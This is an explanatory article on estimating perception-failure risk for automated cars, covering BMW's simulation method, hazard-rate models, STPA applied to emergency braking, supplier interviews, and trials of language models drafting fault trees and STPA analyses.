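Werling and colleagues advise keeping a weak factor, which engineers would normally drop, if it affects several redundant sensors. A factor that slightly raises every sensor's miss rate can cause more simultaneous misses than one that strongly affects a single sensor.

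The remaining factors go into a Bayesian network, which represents what the sensors have in common, as well as braking and injuries. Rain, for instance, shortens the detection distance and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances.

The team also estimates miss rates separately for each scenario, since a stationary car may be hard to detect for several sensors at once. *Components and Their Failure Rates in Autonomous Driving* (Richter, Puig Walz et al., 2023) collects published failure rates, but such rates can only be a starting point because they vary with time and environmental conditions.

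### From fault tree to simulation

In the example, the BMW encounters a partly blocked lane once in 50 hours. If it does not react, it always hits the stopped car, and one such collision in ten is fatal. Werling and colleagues allow this scenario one fatal accident per billion hours, so the probability that the car fails to react can be at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

Showing this directly would take about two million test runs without a failure, so they propose three sensors with two-out-of-three voting. With the miss rates from the pedestrian example, the combined miss rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times too high. If all three sensors were equally good and independent, each could miss at most one stopped car in about 2,450.

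A misprint in the paper could hide this problem. For the blocked lane, where the counts are again 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 runs, the paper lists miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the correct values. With those rates, the voting formula gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, and the design would appear to meet the target.

Werling and colleagues recommend fault trees and event trees for early estimates. They consider them insufficient later on, mainly because each event in a tree either happens or does not. A sensor that detects the stopped car late fits neither case. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and with a deceleration of 7 m/s², the BMW needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres before the obstacle, it hits it at

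√(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 15) ≈ 8.2 m/s

or 30 km/h. A fault tree that counted the late detection as a miss would treat this as a collision at 60 km/h. One that counted it as a success would leave out the collision altogether.

In each run, the simulation randomly draws a set of conditions from the Bayesian network, then a detection distance for each sensor and a braking error. The car brakes once two of the three sensors have detected the obstacle, so the middle distance determines the impact speed. A model based on accident data then converts the impact speed and the vehicles' masses into a probability of injury.

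In 100,000 runs, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. With one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. In the example, the rate for human drivers across all scenarios is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so this scenario alone would make the car more than seven times as dangerous as a human driver.

A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this case, the BMW's speed contributed most, while more precise braking would hardly have reduced the risk. Shortening the sensors' reaction time would have caused more false braking, and lowering the top speed would have made the system much less useful.

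Werling and colleagues saw in the fleet data that cars stuck out into the BMW's lane because the lane next to it was congested. Their better solution was to limit how much faster the BMW may drive than the traffic beside it. A fault tree of sensors and brakes would not have suggested this limit, because it changes how the car drives rather than its components. Werling and colleagues report that the limit brings the risk within the budget, but they give no new risk figure.

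### Failures that meet no hazard

Some hazards are so rare that missing them adds little risk. In one of BMW's examples, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead in a traffic jam. Werling and colleagues estimate that this happens about six times in a billion hours of driving, and they accept the risk without requiring the car to react. Perception can also fail more often than the target accident rate, because many failures happen in traffic situations where they don't cause an accident.

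*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London and Intel, simulates a car that moves at random between six states: normal driving, a false alarm, a hazard it perceives, a hazard it overlooks, a hazard it perceives late, and an accident. The frequency of hazards comes from drone recordings of more than 100 hours of driving on German motorways. A hazard was a situation in which two vehicles could collide within five seconds under certain assumptions about their braking and acceleration. On average, a hazard lasted about four seconds, and the next began 18 seconds after it ended.

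If the car overlooks one hazard in 10,000, their parameters give the following rates:

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Hazard | 160 times an hour |
| Hazard overlooked | Once in about 62 hours |
| Accident | Once in about 570,000 hours |

Popov and colleagues assume that human drivers have one severe accident per 100,000 hours. The car in this example overlooks hazards about 1,600 times as often as human drivers have severe accidents, yet it has fewer accidents than they do.

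Most of this difference comes from the assumption that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident. The researchers had no data for the probabilities behind this figure and chose values they considered plausible. If one overlooked hazard in 100 led to an accident, the car would have an accident every 6,200 hours. Harmless traffic accounts for only a small part of the difference. Hazards are present for roughly a fifth of the driving time, so if misses are spread evenly over time, about four in five happen when there is no hazard.

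They also found that it made no visible difference whether the car overlooked a hazard for 0.8 or 3.2 seconds on average. But in the model, the probability of an accident does not depend on how long the car overlooks the hazard, so this result is not evidence that persistent misses are harmless.

Errors in the car's response have a much larger effect in the model. Suppose the car perceives every hazard but responds to one in a million in a way that leads to an accident. Popov and colleagues put the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours at more than 80%, because the car meets well over a million hazards in that time.

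Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, a paper from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, use a simpler formula:

collision rate = perception error rate × probability of a dangerous situation

They apply it to cars following one another on German motorways and conclude that the perception error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ per hour to limit collisions to one in a million hours. This implies that traffic is dangerous about a tenth of the time. Errors at other times are masked, so perception may fail about ten times as often as the car may crash.

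The formula assumes that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in harmless ones. That is doubtful, since Adee's lidar detector missed more cars in dense traffic, where vehicles also drive closer together. If the error rate in dangerous situations were three times the average, the collision rate would be three times the formula's prediction. Popov and colleagues avoid this problem by using the probability of a miss during a hazard, but a team then has to measure that probability in hazardous traffic.

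## What practitioners report, and how STPA compares

BMW's calculation starts with how often a sensor misses something, whereas system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the commands that a driver or a computer gives the car, such as a braking command. The analyst then works out when each command would be dangerous. Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800 has a worked example of STPA. Nouri, Berger and Törner note in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) that ISO 21448 and the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping recommend the method.

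Supporters say that STPA finds hazards that FMEA and fault trees miss. The best evidence would be a controlled comparison, in which separate teams analyse the same function with different methods. Accounts by a method's developers or users are weaker evidence because they show only that the method is workable. Interview studies are weaker still because they record what engineers think of a method rather than what it found. Much of the published evidence on STPA in cars is of these two weaker kinds.

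### The four steps, applied to emergency braking

Nancy Leveson developed STPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the main reference is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Annex E of ISO/PAS 8800 is five pages long and sets no requirements. Its headings in the August 2024 draft follow STPA's four steps and add a fifth part on safety measures. The emergency braking example below follows the same order, but its content is illustrative and does not come from ISO.

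In step 1, the analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a death or injury. One hazard is that the car gets too close to a person to stop, and another is that it brakes so suddenly that the car behind hits it. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) points out that the analyst needs these hazards at the start. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the hazards come from the vehicle-level analysis.

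Step 2 is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The driver controls the steering, accelerator and brakes, and receives feedback by watching the road and feeling the car slow down. The braking software can also command the brakes. Its feedback is the neural network's list of objects, the car's speed, and the positions of the pedals and steering wheel.

In step 3, the analyst considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

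| The command is | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not brake for a person in the car's path |
| Given | The software brakes hard for a shadow with another car close behind |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software starts braking when the car can no longer stop in time |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software releases the brakes while the person is still in the path |

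In step 4, analysts look for causal scenarios. The controller may give an unsafe command because its logic or feedback is wrong, or it may give the right command but the car does not respond correctly. In one possible scenario for the last row of the table, a pedestrian steps out and the software brakes. The driver notices and turns the wheel slightly, expecting the car to keep braking. The software treats any steering as a sign that the driver has taken over, so it releases the brakes and the car hits the pedestrian.

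In this scenario, the network detected the pedestrian, the software followed its specification and the brakes worked as commanded. A possible safety measure is to keep braking until the steering has moved the car's predicted path clear of the person.

### What the method adds, and where it stops

The braking scenario is the kind of accident that STPA's supporters have in mind. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the handbook on "unsafe interactions of system components, none of which may have failed". Leveson argues that older methods treat accidents as chains of failures and therefore suit modern, software-heavy products poorly. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) describes a case where this matters, in which vehicles from different companies depend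 on one another's behaviour and no single company's FMEA would cover all of them.

The control structure can also include people outside the car. In the conference paper *STPA*, the analysis of a real self-driving project covered safety driver training and programme management as well as path planning and perception.

The claim that other methods cannot find such accidents is too strong. An FMEA team could write a row for "brakes released too soon" and trace it to the rule about steering. HAZOP guide words could lead to the same row. But an FMEA of the braking software does not prompt the team to ask what the driver expects the car to do. STPA does, because its diagram includes the driver as a controller. How much this helps depends on whether the team would have thought of the driver anyway.

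STPA helps less with the neural network itself. The detector is a source of feedback in the control structure, so one cause of "the software does not brake" is that the person is missing from the list of objects. Finding out why the network missed the person is as difficult as in an FMEA, and the analyst has to continue the search in the training data and the development process.

The difficulty is greater when a network gives the commands, because a learned planner has no written rule about steering for the analyst to read, as an ordinary planner does. *UniSTPA* (2025) surveys uses of STPA in automated driving and concludes that they have mostly covered single modules of conventional systems, not end-to-end systems. In a master's thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Zimmermann applied STPA to AI-based driving, with the software Openpilot as an example, and found it especially hard to capture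 behaviour that changes over time without leading directly to a loss. Zimmermann also proposes turning the list of unsafe control actions into a monitor that replaces a network's unsafe commands with safe ones. Such a monitor would need its own reliable view of the road, since it cannot recognise "no braking for a person" as unsafe if it relies on the same faulty list of objects as the network.

### Long lists without probabilities

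STPA produces many results. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have

20 × 4 = 80 unsafe control actions

and, with four types of causal scenario for each, 320 scenarios. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* mentions an STPA of a lane-centring system that identified more than 1,000 unique causal factors. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 factors would take one person about four working weeks.

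STPA gives no probabilities to help a team decide where to start. *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems*, a thesis, recommends adding a "probabilistic link" between causes and unsafe control actions. As a substitute, it ranks causes by their position in a network of causes and unsafe control actions. Poor planning of road maintenance ranked first because it had the most important connecting position. But a cause can have many connections and still be rare, so this ranking cannot replace an occurrence rating. A team could instead make an unsafe control action the top event of a fault tree and estimate probabilities there, though these are hard to estimate for a neural network.

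The results also depend on the analyst. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* reports that critics mainly object to a lack of guidance. Nouri and colleagues give an example of the confusion this causes in the car industry. A system in STPA corresponds to a vehicle function in ISO 26262. Two American guides include the search for unsafe control actions in hazard identification, while another group of researchers places it in the later safety concept, where engineers decide how to prevent the hazards. Two teams could therefore record the same problem in different documents.

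Some of these objections also apply to FMEA. Its ratings depend on the analyst, and a column of occurrence ratings can make guesses look like measurements. A team without good data for the ratings loses little by leaving them out.

### Why counting results does not settle the comparison

Leveson and Thomas consider STPA more efficient than older methods and say it finds more causal scenarios. They developed or promote the method, so their claims are weak comparative evidence. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) comes from a project on fully automated vehicles. The same researchers had earlier applied STPA and safety cases to one adaptive cruise control system and compared them, but that comparison does not show how STPA would perform against an FMEA.

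Molloy and McDermid recorded 26 deviations when they applied their guide words to lane centring, compared with more than 1,000 causal factors in the STPA that York mentions. This does not make STPA forty times as thorough, because a single deviation, such as "the bend appears gentler than it is", can have dozens of causes. An analyst can also raise the count of causes by listing rain, snow and fog separately.

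A useful comparison would count problems at the same level and report the overlap. Suppose an FMEA team finds 40 hazardous scenarios for a driving function, an STPA team finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. If the teams' discoveries were independent, the FMEA team would have found 20 of the STPA team's 50, or 40%. Its own 40 would then also be about 40% of all the scenarios, which gives an estimated total of

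40 × 50 / 20 = 100

Together, the two teams would have found 70 of these, so using both methods would be worthwhile even though neither list is complete. The true total is probably higher, because some scenarios are hard to find with any method. Differences between the teams could also explain the result, so several teams would have to use each method.

### Fourteen safety experts in Sweden

Nouri and colleagues interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry between January and March 2023, for one to two hours each. The experts averaged 15 years in the industry and 12 in safety. The interviews concerned a practical obstacle to STPA, which requires a diagram of the whole function even though a car maker may buy the camera software from one company and the brakes from another.

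| What the experts confirmed | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Car makers and suppliers do not share full technical details | 12 |
| A supplier does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function | 12 |
| A supplier sees only the requirements and information for its own part | 11 |
| A supplier's analysis should cover only its own part | 11 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios | 8 |

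The researchers propose a version called Sub-STPA, in which the supplier skips the first step and starts from the safety requirements that the customer has derived. The supplier then draws only its own elements. For a camera-based detector, this reduces the diagram from eight elements to two. The researchers estimate from this reduction that effort and cost fall by a factor of about four, but they did not measure how long the work took.

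Eleven of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for such a supplier. The researchers took the good precaution of not revealing which of the two versions was their own. However, they asked everyone the questions in the same order, so the experts discussed how little suppliers know about the rest of the car before choosing a version. Nobody used either version on a real project for the study. Even if the 14 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with support from about half to 95% of such experts.

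The restriction also removes part of STPA's appeal, because a supplier whose diagram shows only the detector cannot find the scenario in which the driver's steering releases the brakes. The car maker has to find it in its own analysis of the whole function. Sub-STPA mainly helps the two companies link their results.

A guide from the engineering society SAE instead reserves STPA for the vehicle and its main systems and recommends fault trees or design FMEA for the deeper levels. Nouri and colleagues object that this would make the links between the car maker's and the supplier's analyses less systematic. The concern is reasonable, but a supplier can also maintain those links in an FMEA by recording which customer requirement each failure mode would violate. The interviews do not show which arrangement works better, since the researchers left comparing or combining STPA with FMEA and fault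 trees to future work.

### An event that a low rating can hide

STPA has no exposure rating that an analyst could use to drop an event at the start. This can matter, as the hands-off driving example from Qualcomm shows. Abbaspour and colleagues consider a car on an ordinary road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway and offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts.

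The event got its QM label with an exposure rating of 2. A rating of 3 would have led to ASIL A, and a rating of 4 to ASIL B. The label therefore depends on how often the team thinks drivers use such roads. ISO 21448, by contrast, leaves exposure out of its initial screening.

Abbaspour and colleagues then derive requirements for the software, and these need another round of analysis. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the software classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. The first limit would allow 1,800 of them to be false, so the second is 1,800 times as strict. At 100 km/h, the second limit still allows one false classification per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the paper's example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, at most one in 1,000 of these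 false classifications could lead to such an event.

Another requirement is that the car combine at least GPS, camera and radar. In the example, the location weakens this redundancy because it can cause both camera and GPS errors. The roads look alike, so the camera may mistake one for the other, and they lie close together, so a GPS error of a few metres can place the car on the wrong one. The software is also supposed to request a safe state when its confidence falls below 0.80, which would not help if it were confidently wrong.

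The paper's argument rests on an example from one company, and the arithmetic of its requirements shows that more work remains after a hazard is identified.

### What an assessor can check

Companies often ask an outside assessor, such as exida, which also certifies products, to examine their safety evidence. In *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025), exida's Molly O'Brien explains that engineers generally analyse hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively, but an assessor needs statistics to judge a neural network, even though it is software.

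O'Brien lists seven software checks that do not carry over directly to neural networks: tracing requirements to the code, measuring code coverage, static code analysis, testing each statement and branch, testing units, testing modules, and testing internal interfaces. Code coverage, for example, measures how much of a program the tests have run, because code the tests never run may hide unexpected behaviour. In a typical image network, a single picture passes through every layer, so one test can run all the code without showing how the network handles a pedestrian at night.

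exida recommends identifying the conditions that affect the network most and checking that the data cover them. If λ(x) is the failure rate in condition x, and p(x) is the share of driving in which that condition occurs, the overall failure rate is

λ = Σ λ(x) × p(x)

This is the same weighted average as for a detector that misses more people at night. A team can use it to predict the failure rate in a new region if it has tested the network in all the conditions found there. If the new region has snow and the tests had none, the team has no failure rate for snow to include in the average.

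O'Brien names FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks for clause 13 of ISO/PAS 8800, but not STPA. O'Brien also reports that the industry has not yet agreed how to meet the specification, such as how a company can show that it has reduced the risk enough. Companies are therefore free to develop their own methods, but two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. exida's account is an informed opinion, but the company has a commercial interest because it sells assessments and training in this field.

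In *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi (2024) are more sceptical about calculating safety risk metrics. They consider it practically infeasible for networks with many layers and recommend counting false positives and false negatives instead. Their view is plausible for calculations based on a network's internal structure, but BMW's calculation avoids that problem because it uses only observed misses. Counts alone are not enough to assess risk, which also depends on how long misses last and whether other sensors miss the same object.

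### Fault trees and STPA tables drafted by language models

Because these analyses take so long, several groups have tried drafting them with large language models. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked three chatbots for a fault tree of a lidar failure. Gemini produced a generic explanation that did not mention lidar, and ChatGPT drew an unreadable picture. Perplexity did better once they asked for code that a drawing program could turn into a diagram.

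Its first coded tree had 17 causes, from a worn laser diode to glare, all joined by OR. The researchers wanted standard gates, and their requests led to a series of syntax errors. They pasted seven error messages back into the chatbot until the drawing program accepted the code. The final tree was much smaller:

- Top event: the lidar fails (OR)
  - Hardware failure (AND)
    - The laser emitter degrades
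    - The power supply has a problem
  - Software failure (OR)
    - The algorithm has a bug
    - The processor is too slow
  - Environmental factors (AND)
    - Bad weather
    - Direct sunlight

In this tree, a lidar that loses power fails only if its laser is also degraded, and fog causes a problem only if the sun also shines into the sensor. If each of the two hardware problems had a probability of 0.001, an OR gate would give about 0.002. The AND gate gives 0.000001, which is 2,000 times too low. Shetiya and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model understands AND and OR gates. They corrected the tree's format but not its logic, and the first tree, which they rejected, was more accurate.

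Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on an STPA of an aircraft's wheel brakes, an example from the handbook. They gave it the control structure as a picture, along with lists of losses and hazards, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 causal scenarios. People familiar with STPA then judged the results:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
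| Causal scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

These figures are much higher than those of two earlier trials, in which at most about half the results were correct. But the prompt's hazard lists included some hazards from other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios referred to them. One concerned a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The reviewers marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers had defined a result as incorrect if it did not relate to the system. Counting all 22 as wrong would leave 27 good scenarios, or 54%, which is close to the earlier results. A few of the 22 may still count as good, since one of the borrowed hazards, coming too close to terrain or obstacles, could apply to an aircraft.

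An engineer would also have to correct some of the links between entries. In one published example, the model linked a failure to engage the automatic wheel brakes to the hazard of aircraft flying too close together. But in a separate test of links between hazards and losses, GPT-4o suggested a sensible link that was missing from the handbook.

All these trials used models that are now old. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would not fix the problems with how the researchers judged the results. The share of correct entries does not show which hazards are missing, and a reviewer who accepts a satellite in an analysis of wheel brakes may also accept subtler errors. The handbook example was public, so GPT-4o may have seen the answers during training.

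A trial at Volvo Cars avoided some of these weaknesses. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026) describes a chain of language models that drafts a vehicle-level hazard analysis and risk assessment. Four experts tried it on a real vehicle function that was too new to have been in the models' training data. In a related interview study, experts reviewed the drafts before learning how they had been produced. Four people are too few to measure an error rate, but the company already had its own analysis of the function, so reviewers could compare the two and look for hazards that the language models had left out.
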